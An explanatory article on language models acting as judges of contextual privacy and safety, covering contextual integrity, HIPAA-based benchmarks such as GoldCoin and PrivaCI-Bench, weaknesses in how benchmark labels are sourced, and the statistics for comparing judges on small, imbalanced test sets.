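# Using language models to judge contextual safety and privacy: prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

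## What a judge of contextual safety and privacy decides

A language model can act as a judge by reading a description of a case and returning a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The case might be something such as a disclosure of medical records, a request typed into a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or the steps an automated agent took for a user. The judge may be a large general-purpose model following instructions or a smaller model trained only for this job. In contextual safety and privacy cases, the verdict depends on who is involved, in what role and for what purpose.

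Developers use models as judges mainly because chatbots produce more responses than people can label. A widely used chatbot produces 2,000 responses in moments, while human labelling takes several passes. For the benchmark in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read each request and reply together, scored the safety of the reply alone, and then reviewed again the cases that an automatic check had flagged for large discrepancies. The work can also be unpleasant. The guidelines for people labelling 2,000 chatbot responses, printed in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), open with a content warning, advise regular breaks and offer contact with counsellors. Developers therefore hand much of the judging to models and keep people for setting the standard and checking samples.

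Older software did a simpler version of the job, searching text for strings that look like names, social security numbers or diagnoses and blocking or masking what it found. But a match doesn't establish a violation. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors, who may share their patients' sensitive records for treatment. Suppose a clerk at the same hospital sends the same record to the patient's employer. The two messages can be identical, so a pattern matcher has to treat them alike. It can also miss a violation, because a friend who tells the neighbours about the state of your marriage betrays a confidence without mentioning a number or diagnosis.

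### Five facts about a flow

Most research on contextual judges starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory, still grants that it has become a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. The theory has no presumption against sharing. For example, reporting your salary to the tax office doesn't violate your privacy, but it would be inappropriate for a coworker to ask for the same figure.

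An information flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its context, a sphere of social life such as health care, education or the family. Nissenbaum prefers "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority. A norm may be unwritten, differ between cultures and change over time.

To check a flow against a norm, a judge needs to know five things about it, called the flow parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) illustrates the transmission principle with a patient who tells a doctor about a health problem. The principle there is confidentiality, so the doctor may not tell others. If the patient tells a friend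 instead, the principle may be reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's troubles.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Checklist*, use a small case that works well as a running example: a surgeon, Alice, gives her patient Bob the report on his own operation. Suppose she does so as part of his care and Bob has signed nothing. The case then breaks down as follows.

- Sender: Alice, acting as a surgeon
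- Recipient: Bob, acting as a patient
- Subject: Bob
- Type of information: a surgical operative report
- Transmission principle: in the course of care, with no signed authorization

PrivaCI-Bench puts such facts into a fixed template, in which a sender shares a subject's information with a recipient under a transmission principle. In this case, the completed template reads "Alice shares Bob's operative report with Bob in the course of his care".

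People's roles matter more than their names, because different expectations and laws apply to the same man as a doctor at the hospital, a customer in the supermarket and a father at home. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position*, a critique of how AI researchers apply the theory, that leaving out any of the five parameters makes the analysis inconclusive. This is a practical problem for a judge because real case descriptions often omit details, and a model that still returns a confident verdict is relying on a guess about what is missing.

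### From a statute to a set of norms

Social norms are hard to write down, so much of the research takes its norms from law, a choice that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu dispute. The most common source is the Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which governs what health care providers and insurers may do with patients' information.

The clause that covers Alice and Bob, 164.502(a)(1)(i), reads "To the individual". It makes sense only with the sentence above it, which permits a covered entity to use or disclose protected health information in the ways listed below. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the rule as a tree. It joins the text of each lowest-level clause to that of every heading above it, up to the root, and calls the result a norm. It then uses GPT-4 to label each norm by whether it permits a flow, forbids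 one, states a requirement, makes an exception or defines a term. A single clause can do several of these things.

A permitting or forbidding norm has the following form:

$$\text{inrole}(p_s, r_s) \wedge \text{inrole}(p_r, r_r) \wedge \text{inrole}(p_a, r_a) \wedge (t \in T) \wedge \Omega \rightarrow \{\text{permit}, \text{forbid}\}$$

Here $p_s$, $p_r$ and $p_a$ are the sender, the recipient and the subject, and each $r$ is the role the clause requires of that person. $t$ is the information passed, and $T$ is the category the clause covers. $\Omega$ stands for the transmission principles, which Fan and colleagues split into the purpose of the disclosure, the request it answers, the consent behind it and the sender's relevant beliefs. If every part holds, the norm applies and determines the verdict. In *GoldCoin*'s worked example, one doctor sends a patient's blood test results to another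 doctor for treatment planning. The roles, the information type and the purpose all match a permitting clause, so the flow is lawful.

The formula makes the law look simpler than it is, for two reasons. First, clauses depend on each other. The one that allows disclosure with a patient's authorization, for example, holds only if the requirements in a separate section on valid authorizations are met and a ban on certain uses of genetic information doesn't apply. Second, the Privacy Rule's general standard, as given in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), bars any use or disclosure that the rule does not permit or require. This helps to explain why 269 of the 691 norms in *GoldCoin* permit something and only 40 forbid something. The correct verdict is often "prohibited" because no permitting norm fits, and a judge that looks only for an explicit prohibition will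 miss those cases.

Computer scientists tried to automate this long before language models. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed norms of this kind in formal logic, which a program can check mechanically. But experts have to define the predicates and encode a regulation subpart by subpart, and according to the *Privacy Checklist* paper, no such effort scaled to even one whole legal document. A language model can read both the clause and the case in ordinary prose, but without formal logic's guarantee that the conclusion follows.

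Judging a case against a law means deciding whether the law covers the case (applicability) and, if it does, whether it permits what was done (compliance). According to *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Privacy Rule generally governs what a provider discloses, not what an employer asks. So if Bob's employer rings Alice and asks for the operative report, the rule covers Alice's answer but not the employer's question.

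### Changing one fact at a time

Alice counts as a "covered entity" because HIPAA's definition includes health care providers that transmit health information electronically. A judge has to connect "surgeon" to "covered entity" before it can apply any clause. The five parameters can then vary one at a time. Each row below changes a single fact, either in the original case or in an earlier row.

| Change | Verdict under the Privacy Rule | Reason |
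|---|---|---|
| None: Alice gives Bob his own report | Permitted | Disclosure to the individual |
| Recipient: a second doctor who is treating Bob | Permitted | Disclosure for another provider's treatment of a patient |
| Recipient: Bob's employer | Prohibited | No authorization, and no other clause fits |
| Sender: a neighbour who found the report | Not applicable | The neighbour is not a covered entity |
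| Subject: another patient, a stranger to Bob | Prohibited | Bob is not the individual concerned |
| Employer row, new principle: Bob has signed a valid authorization | Permitted | Disclosure in line with the authorization |
| Employer row, new information: data properly stripped of identity | Not applicable | De-identified information falls outside the rule |
| Second-doctor row, new information: notes from Bob's psychotherapy | Prohibited | These notes need an authorization, even for another provider's treatment |

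The verdict depends on more than one parameter. The employer may receive the file only if Bob signs, and the second doctor may receive it unless it contains psychotherapy notes. Some changes alter only the reason for the verdict, as when the report goes to the second doctor instead of Bob, so a judge could get that row right while citing the wrong clause.

The transmission principle involves the most unstated detail. A valid authorization has to describe the information, name the recipient, state the purpose and give an expiry date or event. If Bob revokes it in writing and Alice knows, the disclosure to the employer is prohibited again. If the employer pays Alice more than the cost of preparing and sending the report, the disclosure becomes a sale, and the authorization must also state that she is being paid. The employer row also has an exception, since a provider may tell an employer certain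 things without authorization in narrow circumstances, with written notice to the patient. A case description that reads "with Bob's consent" provides very little of this information.

The law can also permit a flow that many people would resent. HHS (2002) notes on its website that nothing in the rule stops an employer from making a job conditional on the worker signing an authorization. If Bob signs because he needs the work and Alice sends the report, a judge of HIPAA compliance would be correct to return "permitted", though a judge of social norms might well disagree.

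### Carrying the idea over to safety

Safety judgments have partly the same structure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a common door lock without the key. The answer is part of the course for an apprentice on a locksmiths' training platform, but it could help someone break in if they have just complained that a former partner changed the locks. A filter that checks only the request has to treat both users the same way, so it either refuses the apprentice or risks helping with a break-in.

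*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies contextual integrity by attaching formally described contexts to risky queries, so that the same query can be judged in different settings. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines both safety and privacy as information flows under norms, and uses this shared definition to train one model on HIPAA, the EU's data protection regulation and the EU AI Act together.

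The five parameters fit safety less closely than privacy. In the lock example, the chatbot is the sender, the user is the recipient, the technique is the information, and the terms of the training course supply the transmission principle. But there is no subject, because a lock is not a person, and none of the parameters covers the former partner, who could be harmed. The judge also often has only the user's word for their role. The claim that acceptability depends on the whole situation still applies to safety, so the request alone is not enough to judge a case.

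### The forms a verdict takes

Judges of legal privacy usually choose among three labels: permitted, prohibited or not applicable. This combines applicability and compliance in one answer, whereas *GoldCoin* asks for them separately. "Not applicable" means that the law in question doesn't cover the case, as with the neighbour who found the report. It should not be read as approval, because another law or ordinary decency may still apply.

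Safety judges more often return a binary verdict, safe or unsafe, which suits a system that must either let a reply through or block it. Others give a score. Evaluators in *Safe for Whom?* rated chatbot advice on health and money on a seven-point scale, which leaves room for "somewhat unsafe". A score still needs a cutoff before anyone can act on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists three ways to get a yes-or-no answer from the same model: ask for it directly, ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and cut at 5.5, or take the probability the model assigns to a given answer and cut at one half. These methods may disagree on a borderline case. A few judges may also decline to decide. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests a safety judge on paired situations where a changed context changes the right action. Its diagnostic questions allow "uncertain" as an answer, which is appropriate when a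 parameter is missing.

### Three ways to improve a judge

Prompting changes only the model's instructions, so a builder can try a new prompt in minutes. In direct prompting, the model returns its verdict on a case at once, while in chain-of-thought prompting it first writes out its reasoning, perhaps by identifying the sender, recipient and other parameters in turn.

Retrieval augmentation searches for rules, facts or past cases that seem relevant to the case at hand and adds them to the prompt before the model judges it. For Alice and Bob, it would help to retrieve the three-word clause together with the text above it.

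Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the answer to imitate, often with the reasoning that leads to it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own reasoning and receives a reward based on the outcome. Hu and colleagues, for example, give 1 point when the final compliance verdict is correct and 0 when it is not.

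## Where the correct answers come from

Hu and colleagues reward a model for reaching the correct verdict, so someone must already have decided which verdict is correct. The same is true whenever researchers measure a model's accuracy as a judge. They have taken the correct answers from court decisions, company policies, a legal questionnaire, stories written by language models and the opinions of ordinary people. Each source can distort the accuracy score differently.

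### Court cases

Court decisions are the obvious source of correct answers, because courts apply the law to messy facts and have the authority to settle the matter. Much of the work on HIPAA uses a set of cases that Fan and colleagues built from the Caselaw Access Project, for which the Harvard Law School Library digitized about 40 million pages of American court decisions. They searched it for "HIPAA Privacy Rule", dropped decisions of under 100 or over 30,000 words, and gave the rest to GPT-4. The model picked out the flow parameters, listed the clauses involved and classified the flow. It then retold the background as a story of 200 to 500 words that left out the court's decision. Two people who had studied privacy law for over a year removed cases with no transfer of information, deleted leftover legal analysis and checked the outcomes.

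Fan and colleagues used 107 real cases to which HIPAA applies. They added 107 real privacy cases to which it doesn't, to test whether models can tell when the law applies. For training, they had GPT-4 write 309 synthetic cases, one for each of the 269 norms that permit and the 40 that forbid.

Later papers give slightly different counts. *Privacy Checklist* divides the 214 real cases into 87 permitted, 20 prohibited and 107 not applicable. *PrivaCI-Bench* also reports 214 cases but lists 86, 19 and 106, which add up to 211. The lower counts may be a mistake, because the paper's accuracy figures fit 214 cases (68.69 per cent is 147 out of 214, but matches no whole number of cases out of 211). Three cases hardly affect overall accuracy, but with only 20 prohibited cases, each one changes the accuracy on that class by five percentage points.

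A bigger concern is that the judge is given GPT-4's retelling of the case, not the court record. In one example that Fan and colleagues print, from a lawsuit over a car crash, the defence lawyer writes to the injured man's surgeon without the man's consent and summarizes the medical opinions expected at trial. In the answer key, the label is "forbid" and the sender is the lawyer. But the other side's lawyer is not a covered entity, and neither is the neighbour who found Bob's report. On the facts as told, "not applicable" is a defensible answer, yet it would be marked wrong. Their printed example of a permitted flow probably has the same flaw, since its sender is a county investigator who reports on an elderly woman to a court. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, though the researchers chose which ones to print.

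The retelling may also reveal whether HIPAA applies. Both of those examples read like magazine stories. The printed example of an irrelevant case, in which a woman sues the US government for disclosing her tax return, reads like a court document, with a docket number and citations. If the whole set differs in this way, a judge could separate the two groups by style. Training would encourage this shortcut, because GPT-4 wrote all the applicable training cases and the inapplicable ones are all real. This is an inference from a few examples, but it is a reason to be cautious about one trained judge's score of 99.5 per cent on applicability.

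Even a perfect retelling of a court case would leave two problems. First, courts hear disputes, so they rarely see the routine transfers that make up most of a hospital's day. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA itself, so the rule tends to come up as a side issue in other litigation. Second, court decisions are public, so a language model may have read them in training. Li and colleagues hint at this in *PrivaCI-Bench* when they say that models do worse on their newly written AI Act stories because the models are unlikely to have seen them before and have to reason.

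### A collection of mixed origin

*PrivaCI-Bench* extends the approach beyond health care. Li and colleagues reuse the HIPAA cases and add items for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and other US laws.

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Origin of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | Court cases retold by GPT-4 |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | Permitted: company policies and synthetic stories. Prohibited: court cases |
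| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | Stories generated from a questionnaire |
| Other US law | 11 | 58 | 0 | Cases recorded by the American Civil Liberties Union |

The GDPR row needs the most careful reading. The prohibited items come from case databases and enforcement trackers, which mainly record violations. Li and colleagues took the permitted items from the privacy policies of large companies, reasoning that these companies write their policies carefully to comply with the law. But a policy is a company's own account of what it does, and no court has ruled on it. One of the two policy collections dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply, although Li and colleagues dropped policies from it that had no link to a GDPR provision they cover.

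As a result, the label largely coincides with the kind of text. A judge might get many of these items right by noticing whether a passage reads like a company describing its services or like a complaint about one. Li and colleagues don't report this happening, so this is an inference from how they assembled the data. With direct prompting, GPT-4o-mini scores 92 per cent on the GDPR items and 74 per cent on the AI Act items. The gap could arise because the model is relying on genre, or because it knows the older law better. A builder could test whether a judge relies on genre by deleting the sentences that describe the actual flow and running it again, since accuracy would stay high if it did.

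The AI Act was too new to have any cases, so Li and colleagues took their labels from an online compliance checker. (They call it official, though the site they link to doesn't belong to the EU institutions.) The checker asks multiple-choice questions, such as what kind of organization you are and whether your system is on the EU market, and then gives a verdict. Li and colleagues listed the possible chains of answers, used each chain's verdict as the label, and asked GPT-4o to write a story to match each chain. This gave them 3,000 labelled items without a lawyer judging any of them.

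The weak point is the step that turns the answers into a story. In the printed example, the chain of answers leads to "prohibited" because the system does biometric categorization and social scoring. The story describes EmotionSense, a product that reads facial expressions for use in customer service, security and health care, but it never mentions social scoring. A judge sees only the story, so it has to reach the verdict without one of the facts it was based on.

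Li and colleagues found that the stories lack narrative coherence and that their characters are often abstract legal roles such as "importer" or "operator". When they asked models who was sending what to whom, average accuracy was about 74 per cent on the AI Act items and 81 to 82 per cent on the GDPR and HIPAA ones. A low score on this part of the benchmark may therefore reflect the writing as much as the judge's grasp of the law.

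Three of the authors checked the data by hand, sampling 30 items per domain for each of the three main laws. They agreed with all the sampled HIPAA case labels and with 96.67 per cent of those for the GDPR and the AI Act. This gives some reassurance about gross errors, but not much more. If 29 of 30 randomly chosen labels are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The authors were also checking existing labels, which is an easier test to pass than having outsiders label the cases from scratch.

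People who reuse these items can easily overlook where they came from. Hu and colleagues train and test on 6,348 of them and describe them all as real cases, but GPT-4o wrote at least the 3,000 on the AI Act.

### Cases that leave out the deciding fact

A label can also be wrong by being more definite than the case allows. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who consents to ChatGPT's terms and conditions. The description doesn't give the person's age, and the GDPR requires a guardian's authorization for a child under 13 living in the EU, yet most judges would call the consent valid.

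Li and colleagues checked how often test cases lack a fact that could matter. They split the GDPR into provisions and asked a language model about each one, letting it answer "not sure" when a provision was relevant but the case lacked the necessary detail. For the AI Act, they used the checker's questions and added "none of the above". They found that nearly all of the *PrivaCI-Bench* test items, 628 for the GDPR and 600 for the AI Act, lacked at least one such fact.

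"Nearly all" somewhat overstates the problem, because a short description can't address every provision of a long regulation, and one uncertain answer is enough to count an item as incomplete. Many of the missing facts wouldn't change the verdict, and the model that flags them can make mistakes. Still, the GDPR items average only about 58 words, which is probably too few to settle most questions of data protection law. For an unknown share of the items, the best answer is "it depends", which the answer key counts as wrong.

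### Synthetic cases are easier

Few real cases are available, but testing on synthetic ones instead can overstate a judge's accuracy. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li and colleagues tested judges on both the real HIPAA cases and the synthetic set. Across the five methods that went beyond direct prompting, average accuracy was about 90 to 93 per cent on synthetic cases and 73 to 80 per cent on real ones. The averages for real cases include GPT-4, which wasn't tested on the synthetic set. The five models tested on both sets averaged about 70 to 79 per cent on real cases, so the gap is wider when the same models are compared.

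The difference in scores between real and synthetic cases may be even wider. Half of the synthetic set consists of 309 "not applicable" items, but Fan and colleagues generated no synthetic cases of that kind. They did collect exactly 309 real, inapplicable court cases for training. If these are the same items, half of the "synthetic" test is real, and most of the difference in scores must come from the other half.

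Li and colleagues read the synthetic cases and concluded that the language model had simplified the situations to fit its instructions, which produced naive, unrealistic stories and a test full of easy questions. Their statistics support this. A real case averages 312 words and refers to 4.64 provisions, while a synthetic one averages 187 words and refers to 1.09. The difference arises because GPT-4 wrote each story around a single norm, while real disputes tend to involve several.

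Some stories also state who sent what to whom, so the judge doesn't need to work it out. Fan and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the flow parameters in the plot without listing them. But in one printed example, a nurse reports her hospital for failing to sterilize instruments properly, and the story then states that "the Sender is Jane, the Sender Role is a nurse", and does the same for the other parameters.

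Two experts reviewed the synthetic cases and found the compliance verdict correct in 99 per cent of them. They traced the three conflicts to norms that GPT-4 had misclassified at the start. Even with almost all its labels correct, a test can be too easy to give a builder much useful information.

An easy test can also make a real improvement look small. In *Privacy Checklist*, adding retrieved rules to a prompt that already walks through the flow parameters raised average accuracy on real cases by six or seven points, but on the easier synthetic set the best retrieval method gained only about one point.

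Some synthetic cases, such as the AI Act stories, are hard. But these stories seem to be hard partly because they are confusing, which makes them no better than easy cases as a test of legal judgment.

### Labels that models helped to make

Often no statute or court can settle whether something is safe, so the correct answers have to come from people. Some researchers collect votes from a crowd, as Sun and colleagues do for *CASE-Bench*. Others save labour by having language models do part of the work.

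Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, took the second route. They wanted to know how well models can spot unsafe conversations between people and Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. They started from 43,851 conversation snippets that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots, far too many to read, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Three models classified every snippet. The 8,666 that at least two of them called unsafe went forward.
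2. Three more models classified those. The researchers kept the 1,595 snippets that four of the six models had called unsafe, plus a sample of 700 that at least five had.
3. One of the authors removed noise from these 2,295, which left 2,123.
4. A single trained annotator put each conversation into one of nine categories, eight kinds of harm and "no harm". Separately, 20 models did the same, and their most common answer became the machine label.

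The human and machine labels agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator then reviewed the labels alongside the models' predictions and decided the final answers. Ren and colleagues scored the same 20 models against those answers, and accuracies ranged from 26 to about 86 per cent.

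Revising the labels this way makes the scoring circular. When the annotator changed a label to match the majority of models, the models in that majority gained a point, and a model that had correctly disagreed could lose one. Ren and colleagues don't report how many labels changed at this stage, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could be small, because the annotator may have used the predictions mainly to catch slips. But the final scores don't measure how far the models agree with an independent person, and the 0.59 from before the revision is the better guide to that.

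The screening also limits what the benchmark can measure. If the first three models all missed a subtle kind of manipulation, no conversation containing it reached the benchmark, so judges aren't tested on it. The harmless conversations are unusual too. According to the paper, at least four of six models had labelled each of them unsafe, so a judge's false alarm rate on them is weak evidence of its rate on ordinary chat.

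Both problems could be reduced with little extra work. A second annotator could label a few hundred conversations without seeing the predictions, which would also show how often two people agree. Adding a random sample of the snippets the models passed as safe would give some idea of what the screening missed.

### Whether the law is the right standard

A more basic objection to all the legal benchmarks is that they are presented as tests of contextual integrity but take their correct answers from statutes instead of social norms. In *Position*, which first circulated under the title "Contextual integrity washing for language models", Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that this confuses a compliance violation with a privacy violation. They name both *GoldCoin* and *Privacy Checklist*. Their example is photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

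Under contextual integrity, surveys are not a reliable source of correct answers. They record people's preferences, but a norm serves the purposes of its social context, sometimes against the wishes of individuals. For instance, doctors in the US must report certain diseases to the authorities. Many patients might call that a breach of confidence in a survey, but the practice serves public health.

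Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want a further step that none of the nine projects they reviewed takes. When a flow breaks an established norm, the theory requires evaluating who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of its context. A new practice that breaks the old norm can still pass this evaluation. The evaluation requires people with different kinds of expertise to deliberate, and it seems hard to turn into thousands of labelled test items.

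*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism that researchers often reduce contextual integrity to regulatory compliance. It adds that tools with fixed norms struggle to adapt as social expectations change.

The reasons for using law are mostly practical. Fan and colleagues use it to avoid the difficulty of pinning down social norms. A statute also stays the same until somebody amends it, so two research groups can test against the same text. A model can cite a clause in its answer, and a reader can look the clause up. Decided cases add professional judgments on particular facts, which surveys don't provide. And many of the organizations that would use such a model, such as hospitals, have to comply with the law regardless of what people expect.

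The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the framework can be useful for checking compliance, as long as researchers don't claim to have measured privacy as the theory defines it. That seems right, and it only requires dropping the broadest claims made for the legal benchmarks. A high score on HIPAA cases is evidence that a judge can apply HIPAA, but not that it would notice anything wrong with an authorization that Bob signs only because he needs the work.

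*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) proposes a different test for those who do want to measure norms. The test varies the wording of the prompt to get a reliable reading of how appropriate a model considers each information flow, then measures how far that reading deviates from an expected value. This avoids treating a statute as a complete account of privacy, but someone still has to supply the expected values, which could again come from the law, a survey or a panel of experts.

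## Measuring whether a judge has improved

A builder can run an old judge and a new one on the same set of labelled cases and count the correct verdicts. If the new judge gets more right, it may have improved, it may have got better at the common cases while missing more violations, or it may have scored higher by chance on a small test. It is rarely possible to tell which from one number, and the best number to use depends on what the judge is for.

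### What each measure tells you

Most of the measures are calculated from four counts, which depend on the class of case the judge is meant to detect. If that class is prohibited disclosures, a true positive (TP) is a violation that the judge reports, a false positive (FP) is a non-violation that it reports as a violation, a false negative (FN) is a violation that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a non-violation that it does not report.

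| Measure | Formula | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all cases | How often the judge is right on this mix of cases |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | How often a reported violation is real |
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | What share of the violations the judge finds |
| F1 | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | Whether precision and recall are both high |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of all classes | Whether the judge does well on every class, including rare ones |
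| Balanced accuracy | average of the recall of all classes | How accurate the judge would be if every class were equally common |
| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$ | How far two labellers agree beyond chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | $1-D_o/D_e$ | The same for any number of raters, including ratings on a scale |

In *Privacy Checklist*, Li and colleagues tested Llama-3, a small open model from Meta, on the 214 real HIPAA cases, 20 of which are violations. With direct prompting, the model reported 24 violations, and 11 of those reports were correct. Its precision was 46 per cent (11 of 24), its recall 55 per cent (11 of 20) and its F1 50 per cent. A judge that called all 214 cases prohibited would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 17 per cent.

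In the formula for kappa, $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 90 of 100 replies, and each calls 90 of them safe. Chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is useful for comparing two fallible opinions. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that it is less useful when the correct answers are known, because correcting for chance then serves no purpose and can push a good judge's score towards zero if one class is rare.

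Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the observed disagreement is 61 per cent of the chance level, alpha is 0.39. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) uses alpha to compare 13 models' privacy ratings of 250 texts. Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing because it only compares scores that raters gave to the same text.

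### Common cases hide rare ones

Only 20 of the 214 real HIPAA cases are violations. A judge that never reports a violation but gets every other case right would therefore score 194 out of 214, or 90.7 per cent. Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of model and prompting method on these cases, and the best, GPT-4 with retrieved rules, reached only 89.7 per cent.

The imaginary judge separates permitted cases from inapplicable ones perfectly, but it would be useless for catching violations and would still rank first on accuracy. If it called every violation permitted, its macro-F1 would be about 63 per cent, because its F1 on prohibited cases would be zero and counts for a third of the average.

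A judge that answers "permitted" for all 107 cases to which HIPAA applies gets 87 of them right, an accuracy of 81.3 per cent. Its F1 is about 90 per cent on permitted cases and zero on prohibited ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 45 per cent, and its kappa is zero. An accuracy of 80 per cent on compliance is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell lawful disclosures from unlawful ones.

Real judges can improve in the same uneven way. The table below compares Llama-3's results when it is prompted directly and when it works step by step through rules retrieved by keyword search. The counts follow from the percentages in Li et al.

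| | Direct prompting | With retrieved rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 87.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| Permitted cases judged correctly | 64 of 87 | 74 of 87 |
| Prohibited cases judged correctly | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Inapplicable cases judged correctly | 91 of 107 | 105 of 107 |
| False reports of a violation | 13 | 6 |

Accuracy rose by ten points while the number of violations found fell from 11 to 9. The whole gain came from permitted and inapplicable cases. False reports of a violation fell by more than half, which would help a hospital that wants to stop blocking lawful disclosures but not one that wants to catch unlawful ones.

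Macro-F1 is better than accuracy here, but it also depends on the mix of cases. If violations become rarer, precision and therefore F1 fall even when the judge behaves as before. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81 per cent to 75.

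Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because they want to compare how often different chatbots misbehave. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two chatbots, the difference it measures between them is the true difference scaled by a factor equal to the judge's recall minus its false alarm rate. This factor is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A preserves more of the difference. But a builder whose staff must review every flag could reasonably choose B, since A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. No single measure can settle that choice, because it depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

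### What twenty cases can show

Suppose a judge finds 10 of the 20 prohibited cases. Its recall on the test is 50 per cent, but on another 20 violations of the same kind it might have found 7 or 13. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For yes-or-no results on tests of under 100 cases, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

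$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With an observed rate $\hat p$ of 0.5, $n$ = 20 cases and $z$ = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval runs from 30 to 70 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a judge that misses most violations from one that catches most of them. If the judge found half of 80 violations, the interval would still run from 39 to 61 per cent.

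The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, can give absurd answers on small tests. If a judge finds all 20 violations, the interval has zero width, as though its perfect recall were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

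F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple average over cases. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts and draw thousands of plausible sets of underlying rates from the resulting Dirichlet distribution. They then compute F1 for each set and keep the middle 95 per cent of the values. For Llama-3's F1 of 50 per cent on prohibited cases, this gives a range of about 32 to 66 per cent. A five-point gain on such a small class is therefore weak evidence that a judge has improved.

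### Comparing two judges on the same cases

When two judges have assessed the same cases, comparing them case by case uses more of the information than checking whether their intervals overlap. Some cases are hard for every judge, and this comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

Suppose a new judge gets ten more of the 214 cases right than the old one. It might have corrected ten errors and introduced none, or corrected 30 and introduced 20. The first result is stronger evidence of improvement, even though the gain in accuracy is the same. McNemar's test uses only the cases that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. Arawjo recommends a version that gives half weight to splits exactly as uneven as the observed one. In that version, the probability is about 0.001 for ten corrections and no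 new errors, and 0.16 for 30 corrections and 20 new errors, so the second result could easily be luck.

A reader can't run this test from two accuracy figures, but the totals sometimes narrow the possibilities. Llama-3 made 48 errors with direct prompting and 26 with retrieved rules. In the least favourable case, none of these errors overlap, so retrieval corrected 48 and introduced 26. The probability is still only about 0.01, so the overall gain is probably real. But Llama-3 caught 9 violations with retrieval, down from 11. Even if it missed two of the original 11 and found no new ones, the probability would be 0.25, so the test provides no good evidence that retrieval helped or harmed its ability to catch violations.

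Trying many prompts makes luck a bigger problem, because the highest-scoring prompt is often the one that happened to suit the test. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting customer support messages and repeatedly drew 20 of the 120 messages as a small test. The top scorer on these small tests was an inferior prompt 43 per cent of the time.

The model's judgments can also vary from run to run. Li and colleagues report accuracy from a single run, so their figures don't show how much the judgments would change if the model judged the same cases again. Several runs would show this, but judging the same 20 violations five times only gives a better idea of how the judge handles those 20, without making the test any larger.

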